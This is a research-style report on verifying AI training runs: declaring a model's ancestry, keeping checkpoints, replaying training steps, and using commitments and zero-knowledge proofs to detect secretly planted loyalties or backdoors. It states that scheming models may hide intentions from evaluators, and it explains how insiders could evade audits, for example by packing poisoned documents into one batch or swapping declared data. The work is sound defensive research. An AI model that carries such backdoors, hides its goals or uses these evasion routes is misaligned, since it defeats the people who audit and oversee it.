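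Marin's records of its 8-billion-parameter model show how plans change. Near the end of a run, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, in a phase called the cooldown. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists a proposal to make the model's first cooldown deeper, to see whether that would improve later fine-tuning. A follow-up tried a shallower one. The team concluded that the model's logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens) could grow out of control in the deep part of the cooldown, and that a small penalty called z-loss reduced the problem. A further issue concerned whether to use z-loss by default.

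The team also changed its training plan for the model. Marin's training logs from March 2025 include a main phase, two cooldowns, two branches called "desserts" and a "rewarm", codenamed Phoenix, which raised the learning rate again to continue training. A new cooldown, Starling, followed. According to a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the model had trained on 11.1 trillion tokens by the end of Phoenix and 12.4 trillion by the end of Starling. A company that had declared the first cooldown as the end of training would have had to amend its declaration before the rewarm.

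A list of phases doesn't show which branches contributed weights to the final model. Marin's code is more useful for this. In a sample experiment on GitHub, the training step refers to the step that prepared its data. If every step also recorded the hashes of the weights it loaded, a program could trace the final model's full ancestry. The auditor should rely on such a log rather than on Marin's summary page, which people curate by hand and which includes only experiments with at least one run or report.

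### The runs behind one model

The weights of OLMo 3 Think 32B come from at least eight runs. Ai2 pretrained the model once, then ran midtraining twice with the data in different orders and averaged the two resulting models. It trained the averaged model on long documents and merged the last three checkpoints of that run. For supervised fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates and merged two of the resulting checkpoints. It then used one run of preference tuning and one of reinforcement learning, each selected from several attempts.

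A merge of two checkpoints, A and B, is

merged weights = a × A + (1 − a) × B

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If B differs from A only by a planted change d, an equal merge still contains d/2. That may be too weak to affect the model's behaviour, or it may not, and an insider who expects the merge can make d larger. But a merge is the easiest step in training to check. Given A, B and a, an auditor can repeat the arithmetic in minutes and should get the same file. Ai2 labels the checkpoints from each midtraining run as a separate "ingredient", which lets outsiders do this.

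Other runs shaped the model without contributing weights. To choose the pretraining mix, Ai2 trained tiny models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, scored them, and used a regression to predict the best mixture. Its rule of thumb was five models per category of data, or about 120 for the 24 topics it sorted web pages into. It started this work on an older web dataset because its own wasn't ready, so scores from one dataset helped set the proportions of another. For midtraining, it considered 25 sources of mathematics data, tested them in 80 short runs and kept five.

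An insider could interfere with these trials instead of the data. For example, adding questions about one company to the tests might raise the share of business news in the final mix, even though every document would be genuine and every hash would match.

The smaller OLMo 3 model also influenced the larger one. Ai2 had a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint attempt each reinforcement-learning problem eight times and dropped those it solved more than 62.5 per cent of the time. The larger model's training started from the remaining problems. OpenAI's models influenced even pretraining, because they labelled some of the examples used to train Ai2's topic classifier.

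Each restart gives an insider an opportunity to load altered weights. Ai2 resumed training several times after crashes during its 47 days of pretraining, midtraining and long-context training. Developers may also return to an earlier checkpoint when the loss suddenly rises, and skip the data that seemed to cause it. For each restart, the declaration should record the hashes of the checkpoint saved and the checkpoint loaded, along with any data skipped or repeated.

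### Drawing the boundary by ancestry

If a declaration covers only the final run, an insider could train a loyal checkpoint, a biased filter or a loyal teacher in an undeclared run and then bring it into the final run as an ordinary input. If the declaration covers every experiment in the company, researchers have to document thousands of runs that affect nobody, and the auditor has to find the important runs among all the others.

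A rule based on ancestry avoids both problems. A run belongs in the declaration if its weights, outputs or scores contribute to a model the company releases or uses internally. For any other run, the auditor is told only how much computing power it used. Internal models count because employees rely on them and because these models can help build the next one.

Suppose a company carries out ten runs in a year and releases the model from run 6.

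| Run | What it trained | Share of computing power | Contribution to the release | Declared in full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small model for testing new chips | 1% | None | No |
| 2 | A mathematics model | 6% | Wrote 40,000 training examples | Yes, through its outputs |
| 3 | A model with an unusual architecture | 9% | None | No |
| 4 | A reward model | 1% | Scored answers during reinforcement learning | Yes, through its scores |
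| 5 | A speech-recognition model | 7% | None | No |
| 6 | The released model, from first step to last | 60% | Its weights | Yes, through its weights |
| 7 | A second copy of run 6 with another random seed | 8% | None | No |
| 8 | A model for controlling robots | 4% | None | No |
| 9 | A model for a study of memorisation | 2% | None | No |
| 10 | An image model | 2% | None | No |

Three runs matter, and they used 67 per cent of the computing power. Run 4 used only 1 per cent, but it could have biased every score in reinforcement learning, so a rule based on computing power alone would have missed it. If an engineer later merged some of run 7's weights into the release, run 7 would need a full declaration too.

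That possibility is a problem for the rule, because nobody knows when a run starts whether it will become an ancestor. If the company recorded only how much computing power run 7 used, it couldn't reliably reconstruct the run's data later. Software should therefore hash the code, data and settings of every run when it starts, and keep the underlying files for a fixed period. Researchers don't have to write anything, and the auditor opens the record only if the run becomes an ancestor. The training program should also load only weights, data and graders that have a recorded origin.

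Human decisions are harder to trace. If the team chose run 6's architecture because run 3 had done badly, a strict reading of the rule would include run 3. For OLMo 3, it would include all 80 mathematics trials, even those that led Ai2 to reject a source. A full declaration for each would be excessive. For trials that only informed a choice, the company could declare the settings, the scores and the decision, and keep the rest in case the auditor asks for it. Where a formula turned the scores directly into a data mix, as in Ai2's regression, the auditor should be able to rerun the calculation and retrain a few of the tiny models.

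The same applies to choosing between finished checkpoints. Ai2's staff used informal questions, which they call "vibe tests", to help pick a fine-tuned checkpoint. An insider who influenced that choice could favour the candidate most loyal to the principal. The company should keep the rejected candidates until an auditor has compared them with the chosen one.

AI-written code may stretch the rule furthest. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. If such a model writes the training program, its outputs go into the next model, so the rule counts it as an ancestor. This is right in principle, because a loyal coding model could insert its loyalty into the next model. However, people can review code more easily than synthetic training text. The declaration could name the coding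 model and version used for each change, and auditors could focus on code that affects data, rewards or weights.

The log of computing power has to be precise to be useful. Ai2 had 1,024 processors for about 56 days, or 1.38 million processor-hours. A preference-tuning job on 64 processors for 18 hours uses 1,152 processor-hours, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. If the company could account for its computing power only to within 1 per cent, an insider could hide nearly 12 such jobs. An auditor could detect a secret pretraining run from the log, but for small runs has to rely mainly on the ban on inputs of unknown origin.

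### How often to keep a checkpoint

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes. OLMo 3's batch size implies about 656,000 pretraining steps, so keeping the weights from every step would take about 42,000 terabytes. Keeping them every 1,000 steps would take 42 terabytes. A company could reduce storage further by keeping checkpoints less often in early training than in the later stages, where small amounts of data have more influence.

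| Stage | Steps | Interval | Checkpoints | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 656,000 | 10,000 | 66 | 4.2 terabytes |
| Midtraining, two runs | 47,700 | 1,000 | 48 | 3.1 terabytes |
| Long-context training | 11,921 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.8 terabytes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the extension to OLMo 3.1 | 2,300 | 50 | 46 | 2.9 terabytes |
| Total | | | 172 | 11 terabytes |

The company should add checkpoints before and after every merge, restart and change to the data or rewards. Resuming training from a checkpoint, for instance to re-run a segment and compare the result, also requires the optimizer's internal state. At a typical 12 bytes per parameter, that raises the total to 66 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $16,000 a year, while Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the original training at $2.75 million.

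Storing checkpoints on the same schedule for a model of 5 trillion parameters, the size that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, would take about 10,300 terabytes and cost $2.5 million a year. Keeping only the weights would reduce the cost to about $410,000 a year. Both open projects are preparing for larger models, Marin with its 129-billion-parameter run and Ai2 with training software it released in October 2026, so they may soon face this choice.

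Any practical checkpoint interval is long enough for an insider to tamper with training. Between two pretraining checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the model trains on 8.4 billion tokens, about 20,000 times as many as 250 poisoned documents would contain. More frequent checkpoints mainly help an auditor work out when a behaviour appeared.

### Returning to an earlier version

In a 2026 piece for The Substrate, a newsletter from IAPS's compute policy team, Banerjee proposes keeping old checkpoints so that auditors can examine an earlier, less capable version of a model or re-examine it later with better tools.

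Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model capable of scheming could hide its intentions from evaluators. A weaker version is worth examining because an earlier checkpoint may have learned the same loyalty without being able to recognise a test, so it might reveal in an ordinary conversation what the finished model would hide.

Old checkpoints also let an auditor trace a known behaviour to its source. With 656 pretraining checkpoints, the auditor tests the middle one, discards the half in which the behaviour can't have begun, and repeats with the other half. Ten tests are enough to find the 1,000 steps in which it appeared. Those steps cover about 0.15 per cent of the training text, or 5.5 million documents at OLMo 3's average length. A program can quickly search these documents for whatever the behaviour favours.

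This search assumes that the behaviour stays once the model has learned it. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor slowly faded during further training on clean text, so a test at the wrong moment could send the search in the wrong direction. A half-trained model may also have learned from the poisoned documents but not yet be able to act on them, so an early checkpoint that behaves normally doesn't show that all the data before it was clean. Pretraining checkpoints are also hard to question, because they continue text and have not yet learned to answer as an assistant.

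The argument about better tools applies to every checkpoint, including the final one. If an auditor finds nothing in 2026 but the company keeps the weights, another auditor can try again in 2030 with better tools. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, a company discovers, nine months after releasing its coding agent, that the agent is compromised. If the company had deleted its checkpoints after six months, it would have none left to examine. As with retired teacher models, a company should keep checkpoints while the model or any descendant is in use, and for some years afterwards.

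The archive needs its own protection because many of the checkpoints come from before safety training, which makes them attractive to thieves, and because an insider might want to replace the one that reveals the loyalty. The company should give the auditor each checkpoint's hash when it saves the file, and no single employee should be able to delete a checkpoint.

Keeping the archive can also save training time after an insertion is discovered. If the auditor traced a loyalty in OLMo 3 Think 32B to midtraining, Ai2 could go back to the last pretraining checkpoint, remove the poisoned data and repeat the later stages. On the original schedule, that would take about 11 or 12 days instead of 56.

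## Proof-of-Training-Data: checking that the declared inputs produced the weights

Even if a company keeps every dataset, log and checkpoint, it may have trained its model on something else. An auditor therefore has to check that the declared inputs produced the weights, but repeating the entire training run would cost too much to do often. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for cheaper tests. They define Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a set of weights.

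Proof-of-Training-Data grew out of Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. As Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the person claiming ownership hands over a training record that includes regular checkpoints. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the later one. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed. Auditing a company is harder, because a thief who copied a model lacks the true record and wants to spend less than honest training would cost, while a company has the true record and may be willing to pay for training twice.

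### The transcript and the seed

Choi and colleagues propose that the company give the auditor a training transcript containing the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings needed to repeat the run, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The transcript must be faithful and unique. Faithful means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that the declared data and settings could not have produced. Unique means that the company can't find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. Without uniqueness, an insider could train on loyalty data and afterwards construct an innocent dataset that would produce the same weights.

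Forgers of Proof-of-Learning records had done this by choosing starting weights close to the final ones, or by designing and reordering examples so that each update moved the weights where they wanted. Choi and colleagues block both methods by deriving the starting weights and the data order from the data itself. The company hashes every item, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice and hashes the result:

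s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items, H is the hash function, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is the company's number, which lets the company run several experiments on the same data. Two public random generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data.

Changing one bit of one document changes its hash and therefore the seed, which gives a data order that looks unrelated to the old one. To design an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, an insider has to know what the weights will be when training reaches it. But adding the example reshuffles the data, so the insider no longer knows what those weights will be.

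This rule would also stop an insider from holding poisoned documents back until the end of a run. The chance that 250 randomly placed documents all land in the last tenth of the run is 1 in 10²⁵⁰, and trying all 4.3 billion values of r wouldn't help. But a company that trains in stages needs a separate seed for each stage, and whoever assigns documents to stages can still put the poisoned ones in the last stage.

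### Testing what the model has just memorised

The seed tells the auditor which order the company should have used. To check whether the checkpoints fit that order, Choi and colleagues measure how well a checkpoint has memorised a document:

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" reports that memorisation of a document jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then gradually fades. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern, so the auditor can sample 1 per cent of the documents the transcript lists for each segment (the training between two checkpoints) and check whether memorisation of them jumps at the checkpoint that ends the segment.

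The same measurements put an upper bound on how much declared data the company could have skipped. By definition, 10 per cent of held-out documents fall in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should also fall in that range. If only 1 per cent of a segment's documents do, the company skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

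These tests use about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The auditor measures losses on the equivalent of four 1 per cent samples, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. That figure excludes any repeated training.

### Re-running a segment

Repeating a segment gives stronger evidence. The auditor starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data and gets a result, Ŵᵢ, to compare with the declared checkpoint, Wᵢ. The segment passes if, on nearly every repeat,

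‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ] < ε

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights travelled during the segment. If the weights travelled 10 units on average and the results are 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. The auditor has to set the tolerance, ε, above the error between honest repeats, so a small insertion could go undetected.

To try out the tests, the team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then faked transcripts in four ways.

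| Fake | How the team made it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Glued | The transcript switches to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data declared before the join |
| Interpolated | Blends of two distant checkpoints fill the gap between them | The memorisation test, using 1% of the data, although the loss curve looked normal |
| Data added | One segment includes 50% extra text of the same kind, or 5% extra computer code | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by re-running the segment |
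| Data subtracted | The model skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The estimate of skipped data |

The team also studied Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers publish the exact data order. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models but weakened near the end of training, especially in the smallest one. The skipped-data estimate was too loose to be useful for that model, but re-running did expose a segment of its training that used 1/32 more data than declared.

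The memorisation test found nothing in the runs with added data, because an auditor can't test documents they don't have. An insider could also replace declared documents with undeclared ones, so that the weights move a normal distance. The auditor would then have to notice that the replaced documents were missing from the training run, or happen to re-run that segment.

### Where the method falls short against an insider

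Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a transcript that is wrong about only a few data points. They say their method may miss inserted backdoors, small direct edits to the weights and a temporarily lower learning rate. These are the main concern for an auditor looking for a secret loyalty.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, totalling about 420,000 tokens. A single GPT-2 batch in the verification experiment held 491,520 tokens, so all 250 documents would fit in one of its 18,000 batches. The smallest addition tested on GPT-2 was 5 per cent of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times the size of the 250 documents. The method is therefore useful against a company that substitutes a different dataset or hides a long stretch of training, but gives little protection against an employee who slips in a few documents.

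The method also checks only models that the company chooses to show. To find undeclared runs, Shavit proposes that data-centre chips save hashes, at random moments, of the weights they hold. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the company would have to supply a transcript that accounts for each hash. But Shavit designed this scheme for very large runs, and a short fine-tuning job could escape detection.

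### Why the same inputs give different weights

Auditors need a tolerance because computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each long sum among thousands of parallel threads, so the order can vary. These small differences grow over thousands of training steps.

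Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, separates two reasons why repeating a computation can give different results. Some GPU programs let each thread add to a shared total whenever it finishes, so the order of the additions can change every time. Others always give the same result under the same conditions, which include the chip model, batch size and software version. On one type of NVIDIA chip, updating the CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal activity by 1 to 5 per cent, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

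Changing the number of chips can also change a model's outputs. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a model across four chips instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens changed. With a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper, 18 times as many tokens changed as with a common 16-bit format.

A declaration that supports replay therefore has to describe the machinery as well as the data.

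| What to declare | Why replay depends on it | What an insider could hide there |
|---|---|---|
| Code, by commit identifier, with any uncommitted edits | It determines every operation | A line that adds text at one particular step |
| Library, compiler and driver versions, with file hashes | A new version may add numbers in a different order | An altered library under a familiar version number |
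| Kernels, the low-level GPU programs for each operation | Software may choose among several according to speed | A kernel that changes selected results |
| Precision and rounding rules | They set the size of each rounding error | A small edit to the weights passed off as rounding |
| Optimizer state at each checkpoint | The next update depends on averages of earlier gradients | A push that takes effect over later steps |
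| Learning-rate schedule and other settings | They set the size of each update | A brief change that strengthens an insertion or disguises it |
| Parallel layout | It determines how chips divide and recombine sums | Extra data on one group of chips |
| Seeds | They fix the starting weights, data order and other random choices | A seed picked after many secret trials |
| Chip model and number of chips | Different chips round differently | Work done on machines outside the declaration |

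The declaration must give exact software versions. PyTorch, the most common training software, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. A commit identifier, which version-control software assigns to a saved state of the code, doesn't cover edits that weren't saved to the repository or packages that the program downloads when it starts. Software can record all of this automatically. The bigger burden for researchers is that they can't update a driver or switch to a faster kernel in the middle of a run without logging the change.

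### Logging the rounding and finding the disputed step

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the need for a tolerance, even when the auditor uses a different GPU. The company calculates each layer's output with 64-bit numbers and rounds it to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the digits that rounding discards. Occasionally, a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The company therefore logs which way it rounded values near a midpoint, and the auditor rounds them the same way when necessary.

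Training a 23-million-parameter image model and fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 each produced identical weights across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

Exact agreement also makes it easier to settle disputes, such as when a chief executive contests an auditor's findings. The company hashes its weights throughout training and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The auditor repeats the run and builds another tree. If the roots differ, the two sides use a halving search to find the first step where their hashes disagree. For a run of 18,000 steps with a hash at each one, this takes at most 15 comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat just that step to see who is right.

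The method takes a lot of computation, since the auditor has to repeat the whole run. It also slowed the company's training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Even after compression, the GPT-2 log took about 18 megabytes per step, and each step covered 512 tokens. If the log grew in proportion to the number of tokens, the 8.8-billion-token run by Choi and colleagues would need about 310 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues left the problem of training across many machines to future work.

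A dishonest company could also exploit the log by choosing the rounding directions that lead to the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, since all the possible models come from the declared data and there are few corrections to exploit, but they leave a full analysis of this attack for later.

### Exact replay at larger scale

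Developers themselves want repeatable training, mainly to find bugs. According to *DASH* (2026), the industry is increasingly adopting it as standard practice, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9 per cent. Better engineering is reducing this slowdown. DeepSeek replaced shared running totals with separate ones that it adds in a fixed order, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports minimal overhead for kernels that give repeatable results in pretraining, later training and deployment.

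This kind of repeatability usually requires the auditor to use the same type of chip as the company. Rhyner and colleagues removed that requirement for 4-bit training by making sums exact, so the order of addition no longer matters. They obtained identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model. In their main speed tests, each step took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than with ordinary 4-bit training.

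The most complete demonstration is *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at the company Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs. They fixed the order of every addition, both within each chip and between machines, and made the data order independent of the number of chips in use. They hashed the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state at each of the 80,957 steps and released a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can replay the cluster's work on a single processor, even an Apple laptop chip, and should get exactly the same bits. When engineering problems forced the team to restart, they repeated some steps and used the hashes to check that nothing had changed.

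Without hashing, the training ran 5 to 7 times slower than an optimised PyTorch version. Hashing added about 6 seconds to each step, or 21 per cent of the running time on the full cluster, though the team expects to eliminate nearly all of that by computing hashes on the GPUs. Training 5 to 7 times slower would be prohibitive for a leading company, which would probably choose repeatability on one type of chip, because that slows training less, and give auditors access to matching machines. If the company owns those machines, the auditor also has to make sure that they repeat the calculation instead of returning the logged answer. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checks between rival states, relies on repeated calculations and cross-checks to do this.

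### Replaying reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning because their seed depends on data that exists before the run starts. Shavit leaves it as an open problem. But if the company logs every rollout, an auditor can verify a reinforcement learning run with two separate checks.

One check repeats the update from a saved checkpoint, using the logged rollouts and scores as ordinary data. This would show whether the training program used the scores in the log. The other check regenerates a sample of rollouts to confirm that the declared checkpoint produced them. Without this check, an insider could write a few high-scoring examples of loyal behaviour by hand and record them as the model's own.

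Regenerating rollouts was hard because companies usually generate them with one program and train on them with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed that much of the variation in generated text came from changes in how many requests the server handled at once. The company released kernels whose results don't depend on that number. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that later work with the open-source slime project made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects that have made the generating and training programs agree bit for bit.

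A less demanding option, from Cankaya, is to leave the generating software unchanged and record the batch size at each step, along with the weights, chip model, layout and software versions. With that information, Cankaya exactly reproduced the internal results of a small model, using ordinary processors to imitate four types of NVIDIA GPU. The method covers generation but not weight updates. For rollouts that use live web search, the auditor also has to supply the logged search results.

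### The chance of catching one batch

If an insider adds one undeclared batch to the 18,000-step GPT-2 run, an auditor who re-runs one of the 18 segments at random has a 5.6 per cent chance of choosing the one that contains it. Even then, the change may fall within the tolerance, because it affected only one of the segment's 1,000 steps.

Exact replay removes the tolerance, but the auditor still has to choose the right step. The planted batch breaks the record only where the model trained on it. Every later step starts from the altered weights and follows the declaration, so it passes. For a single batch, the chance of detection therefore equals the share of steps that the auditor replays. If the insider spreads the documents over n batches and the auditor replays a share f of the steps, the chance is approximately

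1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of steps replayed | One altered batch | 10 altered batches | 250 altered batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

For a run as long as Open-1B's, 1 per cent is about 810 steps. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random, nearly all would fall in different batches and be easy to catch. An insider who knew about the audit would try to pack them into one batch. Packing them together might fail to plant the backdoor, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it would.

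More frequent checkpoints reduce the training an auditor must repeat to reach a chosen step, but they don't improve these odds. Saving Open-1B's weights and optimizer state at every step would fill about 1,300 terabytes, while one hash per step would take less than 3 megabytes. A company could therefore publish a hash for every step and keep full checkpoints much further apart. When the auditor picks a step, the company replays the training from the last checkpoint before it and hands over the state just before that step. The auditor checks that this state matches its published hash, then repeats only the chosen step. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the company recreates closely spaced checkpoints on request.

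The auditor should choose which training steps to check only after the company has committed to all the hashes. Some should be chosen at random, and others should cover restarts, changes of settings and unusually large movements in the weights. A 10 per cent chance of exposure might deter a company that values its reputation, but perhaps not an executive who expects a loyal model to help them escape legal punishment.

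The stages after pretraining are much shorter, so the auditor can repeat every update instead of sampling. This would catch even one undeclared batch, and using logged rollouts would avoid having to generate them again. Pretraining would remain the weak point unless several auditors divided its steps among themselves, as Donaghy and colleagues propose for Open-1B. If the auditors covered every step, an insider could no longer secretly add documents during training and would have to put them in the declared dataset, where an auditor could search for them.

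## Keeping a declaration confidential: commitments, escrow and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who replays part of a training run needs the company's data, code and weights. A competitor or hostile state would also want these, so companies have some reason to worry about sharing them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, note that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent. But an executive with something to hide could cite the same risk to keep auditors out. A declaration therefore needs a way to commit the company to its contents without publishing them, and rules for who may read them later.

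### Sealing a short prompt

A commitment has to be binding and hiding. Binding means the company can't publish a commitment to one file and later open it as another. Hiding means nobody can learn the file's contents from the published value.

A plain hash is binding, but it hides only what nobody can guess, and prompts and settings are often short enough to guess. Suppose a grader's instructions are "Give a higher score to answers that praise", followed by a name, and an outsider knows everything but the name. If the outsider has a list of 10,000 executives, a laptop can hash all 10,000 versions in under a second, and a match with the published hash reveals the name.

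To prevent this, the company picks a random 32-byte value, r, often called a salt, and joins it to the prompt before hashing:

commitment = H( r ∘ prompt )

The company publishes the commitment and keeps r and the prompt secret. For each name, the outsider would now have to try about 10⁷⁷ possible values of r. Later, the company gives r and the prompt to the auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the published commitment.

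The length of r has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a company whose prompt was "Ignore errors that favour the chief executive. Reward accuracy." could claim that the first sentence was part of r and show the auditor only the second. Each file also needs its own r, because anyone who learned a shared value could start guessing the contents of the other files. Each document in a manifest needs its own salt for the same reason. Without salts, a publisher who saw the list of hashes could hash its own articles to find out which ones the company had trained on, a disclosure that some people would welcome but the company might not.

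A commitment shows only that a file hasn't changed, so someone eventually has to open the file or test its contents to check that it is harmless.

### A design for checking a run without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose using such proofs to check the training of the largest models. They present a design and cost estimates, but nobody has built the system. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and argue that checking random samples of the calculation would avoid most of that cost.

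Before training, the company publishes one value that binds three things together:

commitment = H( H(specification) ∘ root(dataset) ∘ root(initial weights) )

The roots come from Merkle trees. The specification describes one complete training step, including the model's layers, the optimizer, the number formats, the random seeds and how chips share the work. The auditor sees only the specification's hash. The formula has no separate salt, so the specification is hard to guess only if its seeds are long and secret. A real system should add a salt.

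During training, the company hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model used for the estimates, this produces 756 roots per step, covering about 35 gigabytes of numbers. The company links each step's roots to the previous step's, so it can't replace an old root without detection.

A company could still invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened. The auditor therefore installs a network tap, a device that copies and hashes the traffic between servers without altering it. The company's records must match the tap's. A weaker version relies on signed software in the company's own network cards. Neither version captures traffic between chips inside the same server.

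The auditor then issues random challenges, starting with documents picked from the committed dataset, on which the company must prove that it ran one correct training step. For later steps, the auditor chooses a random seed before training and publishes a salted commitment to it. Once the company has frozen its records, the auditor opens the commitment, and the seed determines which steps and numbers to check. Because the commitment is hiding, the company can't learn in advance which steps it needs to run correctly. The commitment is also binding, so the auditor can't change the selection afterwards.

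To answer a challenge, the company repeats the step and feeds the intermediate numbers into a public checking program, which confirms that they match the earlier hashes and recalculates a random selection of them. With 4,605 samples from a set of results, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the weights, the data or the specification.

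### What the proofs would cost

The estimated overhead for the company is 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million training run.

| Part | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making every calculation repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | An estimate that assumes better software than now exists |
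| Keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps | Under 0.1% | A calculation for 81 terabytes of storage |

The largest part is also the best supported, but the measurements cover only one way of dividing a model among chips. Another common method splits each layer across the chips in a server. Making that method repeatable with existing software would reduce the communication speed between those chips by at least 64 per cent, although a purpose-built program might avoid most of the loss.

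Answering challenges costs extra. A proof of one operation would cost about $12, and a proof of a whole step about $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mixture of the two costing $326,000 for a run of 100,000 steps, but only ten of the proofs would cover a whole step. If an insider altered a single step, those ten would have a 0.01 per cent chance of including it. Raising the chance to 1 per cent would take 1,000 whole-step proofs, costing $14 million. Performing one step of such a run costs about $1,000, so proving it costs roughly 14 times as much. An auditor whom the company trusts with its data could check far more steps for the same money by replaying them.

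The design is better at exposing large amounts of undeclared data. If a company trains on α times as much data as it declared, and the auditor opens the inputs to Q random steps, the chance of detection is

1 − α^(−Q)

Seven openings give a 99 per cent chance of catching a company that used twice the declared data. But if someone added 250 documents to a corpus of 250 million, α would be 1.000001 and the auditor would need about 4.6 million openings. If the 250 documents were already in the declared dataset, every proof would pass.

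Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, was done correctly in the number formats that GPUs use. They say nobody has done this even for a model with a million parameters, and that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

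The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, as DeepSeek's do. Its designers expect to add both without starting again, and recommend beginning with reinforcement learning that uses fixed scoring rules, such as tests for code. Until then, a company could prove claims about pretraining while an insider planted the loyalty in a later stage.

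Researchers would lose some freedom too. The checking program rejects any operation it doesn't support, so a team with a new kind of layer would have to wait for someone to extend the program. The company also fixes the dataset before the first training step. If it changed the data mix partway through, as the K2 team did, it would need a new commitment and probably a new opening proof.

### Recording everything and sampling later

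*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a simpler principle: "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Cankaya designed the system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips, but an auditor could apply the principle to a company.

Network taps hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The outside verifier receives only the hashes. The developer stores the data and writes a manifest matching hashes to files. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching data into an isolated computing environment in the developer's building. Each side has its own computer there, which reassembles the files, checks them against the hashes and repeats the servers' computation. The environment releases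 a result only if both computers agree.

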